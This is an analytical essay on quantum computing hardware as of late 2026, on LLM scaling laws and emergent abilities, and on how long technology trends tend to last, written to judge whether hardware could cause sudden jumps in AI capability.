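### Quantum hardware in late 2026

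Hardware is the more encouraging part of the story. Quantum error correction spreads each logical qubit over many physical ones and checks them repeatedly for errors. If the physical error rate is below a threshold, a larger group makes the logical qubit more reliable. For the surface code, a common scheme for arranging the physical qubits in a grid, Eisert and Preskill give

logical error rate ≈ 0.1 × (physical error rate / threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

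Here d is the code distance, a measure of how many errors the group can correct. With a physical error rate of 0.1 percent, a threshold of 1 percent and a distance of 19, the logical error rate is 10^-11. This distance requires about 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, or about a million for a computer with 1,000 logical qubits.

#### Error rates

In October 2026, Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers from electrically charged atoms (trapped ions), announced the best error-correction result so far. According to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, the company's 98-qubit Helios machine had a logical error rate of 0.0005 percent per round of error checking, compared with 0.0772 percent for Google's Willow, which uses superconducting circuits. *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026) reported between 0.56 and 0.74 percent in a neutral-atom experiment,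 about a thousand times the Helios figure, though the error-correcting codes and tests differ.

Helios has improved quickly. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), published in September, reported an error rate of 0.021 percent per round with one code and a rate 4.5 times lower with a larger one. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) describes the October record, which used groups of 7, 19 and 37 physical qubits. Each increase in size cut errors about 12-fold, according to Quantinuum (2026), whereas each increase in code distance on Willow only halved them.

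If the 12-fold improvement continued, six more increases would bring the error rate to about 2 × 10^-12. Each logical qubit would then need 271 physical ones, so 100 logical qubits would need about 27,000. Quantinuum itself projects about 30,000 physical qubits for an error rate of one in a trillion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026).

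However, the record is for storing information, and calculating with it is harder. A simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000, more than ten times the storage error rate. Helios is also too small to hold more than two of its best logical qubits. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved, called the result impressive but said it is not yet clear whether errors will stay as low in more complex operations.

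#### Larger calculations

In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a larger calculation, which used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. It took 15 minutes, and logical errors were ten times rarer than physical ones. In late 2024, the record for logical qubits linked together in one quantum state was 24, according to Live Science's *New quantum computing milestone smashes entanglement world record*. The two experiments did different things, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the pace of progress.

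The IBM calculation sampled from a distribution chosen to be hard for ordinary computers, and it has no direct use in AI. Training would need far more operations. By Wolf and colleagues' figures, a single run of the method proposed by Liu and colleagues takes at least 10^17 T gates, and reading out the full result takes ten billion such runs.

#### Speed

Superconducting gates take tens of nanoseconds, while trapped-ion gates typically take tens of microseconds, and moving the ions adds further delays. Gundlach and colleagues found that an earlier trapped-ion computer, IonQ's Aria, was about 1,000 times slower than superconducting machines and 1,000 times more expensive per gate. Trapped-ion machines have the lowest error rates, but they are among the least able to overcome the speed disadvantage. Neutral atoms have faster gates than ions, but moving and measuring the atoms is slow.

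IBM's processors reached 330,000 circuit layers (sets of gates that run at the same time) per second in late 2025, 65 percent more than in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 'Quantum Nighthawk' 120-qubit processor and software stack*. AI chips' performance per dollar has been improving by 49 percent a year. If both rates continued and quantum computing prices stayed the same, quantum computers' handicap relative to AI chips would shrink only about threefold in ten years. Better error correction could reduce it further.

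#### Roadmaps and past delivery

IBM has mostly kept to its recent schedule. In November 2025, it promised to deliver a processor by the end of 2026 that could run 7,500 gates, according to Express Computer's *IBM delivers new quantum processors, software, and algorithm breakthroughs* (2025). In September 2026, it introduced the Nighthawk r2, which IBM says can run more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits. It has also moved up its target for linking 1,000 qubits from 2028 to 2027. IBM expected outside researchers to confirm a quantum advantage by the end of 2026, and it has released the circuits and results of its July experiment for them to test.

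The next targets are much harder. IBM plans to deliver Starling, an error-corrected computer, in 2029. Infobae's *Qué es Quantum Nighthawk y cómo logra ser la primera computadora cuántica* (2026) gives its planned capacity as 100 million operations, a billionth of what one run of the training method needs. Quantinuum plans its own error-corrected computer, Apollo, by 2029. A US Energy Department competition has a target of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 "hard" operations by the end of 2028, according to OKdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. That is more than 200 times as many hard operations as in IBM's experiments so far.

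Other companies' targets have been less reliable guides to the state of the field. In early 2024, Live Science's *World's 1st fault-tolerant quantum computer launching this year* (2024) reported that the start-up QuEra planned a 10,000-qubit machine for 2026. In November 2025, Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reported that a Harvard-led team that works with QuEra had used 448 atoms in its most advanced error-correction experiment. Dolev Bluvstein, who led the study, said the design could in principle grow much larger, but that building a computer with millions of qubits still posed many technical challenges.

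The US defense research agency DARPA is testing whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs. In October, DARPA moved IBM to the stage in which outside experts test the hardware. A machine could pass by doing valuable chemistry, so passing would not show that it could train AI.

### What optimists expect

*From Promise to Practice* (Holzmann, 2026) argues that the first uses of a new kind of computer are a poor guide to its later importance. ENIAC, a 30-ton computer from the 1940s, did little more than arithmetic, and a single fault could ruin a calculation. GPUs often ran programs written for ordinary processors more slowly than those processors did, until researchers redesigned the programs. Holzmann acknowledges that quantum computing has not yet had a clear impact on industry.

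The comparison with GPUs is weaker for AI training. When Raina and colleagues tried neural networks on a gaming card in 2009, it was already up to 72 times faster than an ordinary processor, which gave researchers a practical reason to keep improving their programs. Quantum computers start out about 10^13 times slower and would have to close most of that gap before AI developers saw any benefit.

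Gundlach and colleagues see more promise in the possibility that working quantum computers will help researchers discover better algorithms. Much of what works in neural networks came from experiments rather than proofs, and nobody can yet run such experiments on large error-corrected quantum computers. They note that researchers have already reduced the computing resources needed for some quantum chemistry algorithms by many orders of magnitude. Progress in GPUs may also stall in the 2030s, which would stop quantum computers' disadvantage relative to GPUs from growing.

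Eisert and Preskill are optimistic about quantum computing in general and see some signs that it could speed up training for certain neural networks. Still, they say its potential to give a useful advantage in machine learning is largely unknown. The proven advantages apply to specially constructed problems, while real training data are noisy and have little of the structure that quantum algorithms need. Eisert and Preskill expect early uses to be mainly scientific, and think Grover's search probably won't be valuable for many decades.

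### Discoveries that would change the result

A better algorithm could help more than a faster machine. If a quantum algorithm needed only the fourth root of x steps instead of the square root, the break-even size would fall from 10^26 to about 2 × 10^17. The quantum computer would finish a problem of that size in about 20,000 steps, or a fraction of a second. But the algorithm would have to work on ordinary neural networks and avoid the overhead of loading data and reading results.

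To speed up the multiplication of matrices with 16,384 rows through better hardware alone, engineers would need to cut the handicap about 600-million-fold, even if loading data took no time. Gundlach and colleagues say that quantum computers using particles of light might be fast enough to change their conclusion about matrix multiplication, but only with QRAM. Reliable QRAM for 500 trillion items could make quantum clustering worthwhile even at today's speeds.

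To use the method of Liu and colleagues, developers would need a more efficient way to read the results and a way to avoid calculating the effect of every weight in advance. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the advance calculation might be avoidable for networks with a simple repeating structure, where a short rule could generate those effects as needed. No such rule is known for neural networks in general.

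## Whether more computing power produces jumps in AI capability

Faster hardware produces a step change in AI only if AI systems improve sharply with more computing power. Language models improve gradually by the most direct measure. Their scores on particular tests sometimes rise very fast, partly because of how those tests are scored. Progress across many tests also sped up in 2024, but a new training method explains that better than any new chip.

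### The scaling law of 2022

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical p of about 14 percent.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their final losses:

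L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that come from the fit.

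Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should increase at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens. Under an earlier rule, from 2020, the developer would have used 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as many tokens.

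To test their rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing power as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent correctly, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

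Later work supported the rule more than the constants in the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 results off a published graph and fitted the formula to them again. The original constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The new constants imply about 20. One of the original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

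The table uses both sets of constants to estimate what ten times as much computing power would do for Chinchilla:

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect model (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Extra loss from limited weights | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total loss with ten times the computing power | 1.86 | 1.92 |
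| Fall in loss | 3.7% | 2.7% |

With the corrected constants, the typical probability of the right token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent, and no amount of computing power could raise it above 16.2 percent. Even a sudden 32-fold rise in computing power would lower the loss by less than 4 percent.

Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in capability. By the corrected formula, Gopher's loss is 2.00, only about 1 percent above Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU.

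The 2022 rule is now partly outdated as a guide to training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per weight is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to weights stays nearly constant only because α and β are almost equal. The formula also covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from later stages of training.

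### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

People who use AI care about what it can do rather than its loss. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) say that performance on direct measures such as loss improves continuously, while capabilities such as solving coding problems may emerge abruptly.

OpenAI reported an early case in its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Its second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, was much worse at arithmetic than the largest, with 175 billion, which could reliably add and subtract two-digit numbers. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the results of the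 smaller models. These are some of their examples:

| Ability | First model to show it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion weights | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Gaining from written-out steps on math word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion weights | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
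| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion weights | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The last example shows how wrong a forecast could be. GPT-3 did no better than chance at the task after being given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times as much training compute.

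But a jump on a graph of model size is not necessarily a jump over time. The larger of the two GPT-3 models used about 13 times as much training compute as the smaller one, with no model in between. The compute used in the largest training runs now grows fivefold a year, so a 13-fold increase takes about 19 months. Developers who released models at regular intervals over that period might see steady improvement.

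### A ten-step task

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of the apparent jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. If the model scores only when every step is right,

chance of scoring = p^10

Now suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power halves −ln p, the loss on a single step. The constants are invented, but the smooth improvement is the kind that scaling laws describe:

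| Computing power | Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting the whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 7.1 | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | 8.4 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 9.2 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 9.6 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 9.8 | 81% |

When each step earns credit, the first model gets half marks and later models improve by less and less. With all-or-nothing marking, the first model almost never scores, and the biggest gains come after a hundredfold increase in computing power. On a test of 50 such tasks, the first model would probably score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

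Even all-or-nothing scores rise gradually here. Going from 3 to 42 percent requires 100 times as much computing power, which would take almost three years if computing power grew fivefold a year. The rise looks steep mainly because graphs show each tenfold increase in model size as the same short distance.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then gave the models many more problems and marked only whole answers. Even the small models scored above chance, and scores fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts, where p is the probability of getting a digit right and L is the number of digits.

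"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under just two of its 39 main scoring methods. One requires the output to match the answer exactly. The other gives full marks if the correct choice has the highest probability and no marks otherwise. With two choices, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49 to 51 percent goes from no marks to full marks.

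### Replies to the scoring explanation

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation and found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a multiple-choice answer counts as correct only if the model gives it the highest probability.

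*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tried two continuous measures on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval. The measures were the probability a model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. By both measures, models made no real progress until their training loss fell below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes this to mean that researchers should ask what a score indicates about mastery of the task, as well as whether the measure is continuous.

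This result is a good reason to doubt that scoring explains everything. However, a threshold in loss marks where improvement begins, which is different from a step change because the improvement may be gradual after that. Since loss falls smoothly as computing power increases, researchers may be able to predict when the next models will reach a threshold they have already found.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) raises a different objection, based on experiments with small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On addition problems longer than those in the training data, the models fell into two groups, one much better than the other. The split also appeared on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. If larger models are more likely to land in the better group, average performance rises smoothly while each model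 either gets the ability or doesn't. That would matter for the largest models, because a developer can usually afford to train one only once.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. Both studies used small models, so they show that real jumps can happen, but not how common they are in large models. Some apparent jumps have more ordinary causes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the argument that larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt, and that extra training in following instructions helps them further.

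Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation probably covers most of the published cases, but all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step fails. A model may therefore become useful to customers quite suddenly, even though the reliability of each step has risen slowly.

### The jump of late 2024

A single test can't show whether AI as a whole has jumped. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score per model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The statistical method treats a model's ability and the difficulty of each test as points on the same scale. Epoch AI uses this formula for a related index of math tests:

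chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. When a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, it has an even chance of answering correctly. If ability rises steadily, the score on any one question stays near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off near 100 percent.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI.

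| Model | Release | Reasoning model | ECI | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | yes | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 | fixed |
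| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | yes | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | yes | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Between June and December 2024, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, the best score rose by 12.7 points. This was a real jump, but it counts as a step change only by the slowest of three trends. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score had risen by only about 3 points a year, and at that rate the gain is worth about four years of progress. At the rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, it is worth about two years. Epoch AI has also estimated a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024, using uncertain data that go back to 2021, and at that rate the gain is worth about a year and a half. The gain also came in two roughly equal parts, three months apart.

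No jump as large occurred in the next year and a half, although the frontier has risen quickly since 2024. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, no new model raised the record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the faster rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures (METR's time horizon, the ECI and the math index), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

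The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. There was also only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so a change could have been missed. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

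The dates don't match perfectly either. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent that October. A fitted trend line that can change slope but not jump may bend before a sudden rise, which would explain the April date. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an ECI point depends on modelling assumptions, and that the choice of tests depends partly on what current models can do. The ECI and the time horizon could therefore share a measurement error, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

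### What caused it

According to Epoch AI, developers let models do more computing for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning within the same few months. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Two DeepSeek models come close to a controlled experiment. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, 25 days later, R1, a reasoning model it built by training V3 further. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7, and their 90 percent intervals don't overlap. A new generation of chips could not account for this 6.6-point gain, which is more than a year of progress at the rate for non-reasoning models.

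The timing also counts against hardware as the direct cause. Performance per dollar barely rose before the middle of 2024, and Blackwell chips became common only later. The 2017 jump from Tensor Cores was larger than any improvement in chips around the time of o1. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI reportedly trained at more than one site, scored 5 points below o1 despite coming out two months later.

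But the new methods use a great deal of computing power. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three tests by their price. It found that the cost of running the best models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. In one earlier test, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on its o3 model.

To separate the effect of better models from that of higher spending, they estimated how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the estimate with the cost of running the test held constant. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this halved the estimated rate of progress. It made much less difference on the programming and math tests. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have raised scores more on those tests, since it doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

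Hardware therefore contributed to the jump but did not determine when it happened. Reasoning models would have been far too expensive to train and run on the computers of 2012, but years of cheaper computing made them affordable. Steady growth in hardware can lead to a sudden gain in capability when someone finds a clever method after the computing power it needs is already available.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

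The fastest recent rise in AI scores came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every puzzle. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in late July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent at the start of September.

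Percentages are misleading near zero, so a 125-fold rise in under six months may not be the step change it appears to be. The ECI method gives a reason to look at the odds instead, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose from 0.005 to 0.43 in about four months, then to 1.7 in about six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but they fit fast and fairly steady progress through the steep part of an S-shaped curve.

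GPT-6 Astra doubled the record on ARC-AGI-3, but the test is also too new for anyone to convert that gain into years of progress, and its designers built it to defeat the models of the time. On the ECI, which combines many tests and goes back further, Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra 167 points. That is about 4.5 points more than Claude Fable 5 had in June, or about four months of progress at the current rate, which puts GPT-6 Astra only slightly ahead of the trend.

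Hardware explains little of the rise. In just over five months, the best GPUs get about 26 percent faster at their long-run rate, and the largest training runs roughly double. The software around a model made a bigger difference. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in its context. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one shows how much a score can change without new chips or changes to the model's weights.

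### How much progress comes from software

Better software reduces the computing power needed for a given result. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93 percent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. The price-performance of chips doubled about every two years, which explains a factor of four. The number of operations needed halved every nine months, which explains a factor of about 40. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 160, so software accounted for most of the saving.

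Suleyman's figure of a halving every eight months means that software makes training language models about 2.8 times as efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) compares models on a common scale of ability like the ECI's and gives a somewhat higher estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition among sellers account for part of this. To isolate the effect of better software, they removed the effect of competition by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, then divided by the improvement in chip prices. They attributed the remaining drop, about threefold a year, to software. Prices fell much faster for the best results. On GPQA-Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and only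 1.7-fold in the lowest.

A rough sum shows where hardware fits in. If spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year, performance per dollar 1.49-fold and software efficiency threefold, then

3.5 × 1.49 × 3 ≈ 16-fold a year

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 45 percent of the growth, software 40 percent and better chips 15 percent. Doubling chip performance would add only as much as three months of this combined growth.

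The calculation assumes that software improves at the same rate however much computing power a developer has. That is probably wrong, because some improvements help developers of large models much more than developers of small ones. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the 2020 rule for dividing a training budget to Chinchilla's rule reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2, from 2019, and by a factor of 4 for one the size of PaLM.

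Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. When they removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. They could explain most of the rest only by including gains that grow with scale. The largest came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows as computing power increases.

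This makes hardware more important than you would guess from its 15 percent. If the best software ideas pay off only at large scale, a slowdown in computing power would also slow the gains from software, as Whitfill and colleagues assume for a different reason. Hardware also has another way to produce a surprise, because a method that looks no better than its rivals in small experiments may turn out to be far better when someone tries it on a large computer.

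### How rare large jumps are

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of just under 40 technological measures, such as the length of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It found ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. The most extreme was the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. Another of the ten was the discovery in 1987 of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

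Jumps are probably rarer than this record suggests, because the researchers chose many of the measures after someone had suggested them as likely examples of jumps. AI's best-known advances also amount to much less than a century of progress. AI Impacts did not find even ten years of progress in AlexNet's 2012 result, and the gain from o1 was worth about four years at most.

Some of the ten jumps came from size rather than discovery. The backers of the steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, paid for a ship far larger than any before it. An AI company could try the same thing by spending 100 times as much on one training run as anyone had before. By the corrected scaling law, a Chinchilla-style model would then have a loss about 4 percent lower. Whether capability would jump depends on which thresholds lie within that 4 percent, which researchers can't yet predict for abilities no model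 has shown.

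## How long trends like these have lasted

Most forecasts about AI hardware extend a past growth rate. Records of other technologies show that this usually works for about a decade, with wide margins of error, unless the trend depends on something that runs out. The trends behind AI range from one that has lasted over 50 years to one that ended around the time its discoverers published it.

### Testing forecasts on past data

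Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years. For each technology, the researchers used hindcasting, which means they fitted a formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened later.

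Two of the formulas matter most here:

Moore's law (general form): cost = B × e^(−rt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

In the first, cost falls by the same percentage every year, where t is the time in years and r is the rate. In the second, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage every time x, the total number of units ever made, doubles. B is the starting cost, and w sets how much the cost falls with each doubling.

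Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two formulas usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Their forecasts are similar because, as Nagy and colleagues found, total production had grown exponentially in almost every case. When production grows at a constant rate g, both formulas describe the same curve, with w = r/g. The data therefore can't show whether costs fall because time passes or because factories make more.

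The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. A more complicated formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes every year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random amount. The random changes add up, so costs can wander away from the old trend line and never return to it. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It gives

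variance of the forecast error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

- τ is the number of years ahead.
- m is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster used to estimate the drift.
- σ is the standard deviation of the random yearly changes, measured in natural logarithms. With a σ of 0.24, random changes of around 24 percent a year in either direction are normal.

The first term, τ, comes from future random changes. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the yearly drift, an error that repeats in every year of the forecast.

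Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Unusually good years tended to follow one another, as did bad ones, and the model fitted well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead.

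The study left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. For decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were consistently too low by about a factor of three. Someone choosing a technology in the 1950s could not have known whether its costs would fall, so the study's results apply only to technologies that are already improving.

### A ten-year forecast of GPU speed

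The same arithmetic works for speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend for the best Nvidia GPUs has a drift of about 0.52 a year, from 18 years of data. Farmer and Lafond did not study GPUs, so σ has to come from similar technologies. They found a σ of 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, both of which improved at about the same rate as GPUs. With the lower value,

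most likely gain in ten years = e^(10 × 0.523) ≈ 187-fold

standard deviation = 0.24 × √(10 + 100/18) ≈ 0.95

A 95 percent range covers about two standard deviations on each side. It runs from 29-fold to 1,200-fold, or from 40 to 103 percent a year. The table shows how the range widens with a larger σ and with Farmer and Lafond's correction for runs of good and bad years:

| 95 percent range for the gain in ten years | Without the correction | With the correction |
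|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.24, as for transistors | 29-fold to 1,200-fold | 16-fold to 2,200-fold |
| σ = 0.38, as for DRAM | 10-fold to 3,500-fold | 4-fold to 9,500-fold |

The corrected ranges are more reliable because the simple formula understated the real errors. At the low end of the widest range, GPUs would improve by only about 14 percent a year.

Past GPU growth also includes a one-time gain from the introduction of Tensor Cores. At Epoch AI's growth rate for ordinary cores, speed would rise only 22-fold in ten years, which is within three of the four ranges.

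### Transistor density

Transistor density is the best-known case of a trend that outlasted forecasts of its end. Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law* quotes an article from the mid-1990s, when a new chip factory already cost over $1 billion and transistor densities seemed close to their theoretical limits. The article said that people were "once more" asking whether the trend could go on, and correctly argued that it could.

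Gordon Moore said that he could never see more than a couple of chip generations ahead before some kind of wall, but that "those walls keep receding", according to Physics World. One reason is that engineers had several ways to print smaller patterns. ASML's *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* lists shorter wavelengths of light, lenses that gather light from a wider angle, water between the lens and the wafer, printing one layer in several passes, and extreme ultraviolet light. ASML makes chip-printing machines, so it has an interest in describing the trend as healthy, but its list still shows that the trend did not depend on one method.

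In the same interview, however, Moore named two limits he could see no way around, the speed of light and the size of atoms. The failure of earlier forecasts is weak evidence about limits of that kind. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, chip designers report that progress has slowed since around 2010, to slightly below the pace of Moore's law. In 2022, Nvidia's chief executive called the law dead, while Intel's disagreed.

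#### The rising cost of research

Keeping the trend going took far more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wages of highly skilled workers. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The paper assumes that the number of transistors doubled every two years throughout, which implies that research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. By its equation, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors would have been doubling only every 36 years by 2014.

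Estimates of the fall in research productivity range from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on whose research is counted. The highest estimate includes only Intel and its rival AMD. Intel did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so the 352-fold estimate mostly reflects the growth of one company. Missing records from the early years could also make the fall look larger than it was. But a slowdown in Moore's law would mean that productivity fell even further.

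Agriculture shows the same pattern as chips. Research on corn and soybean seeds rose about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while crop yields grew at a fairly steady rate.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the need for more people is unsurprising, because going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far bigger achievement than the first doubling. This is a fair criticism of economic models in which constant effort produces exponential growth. It doesn't help a forecaster who expects exponential growth to continue, because the research still gets more expensive.

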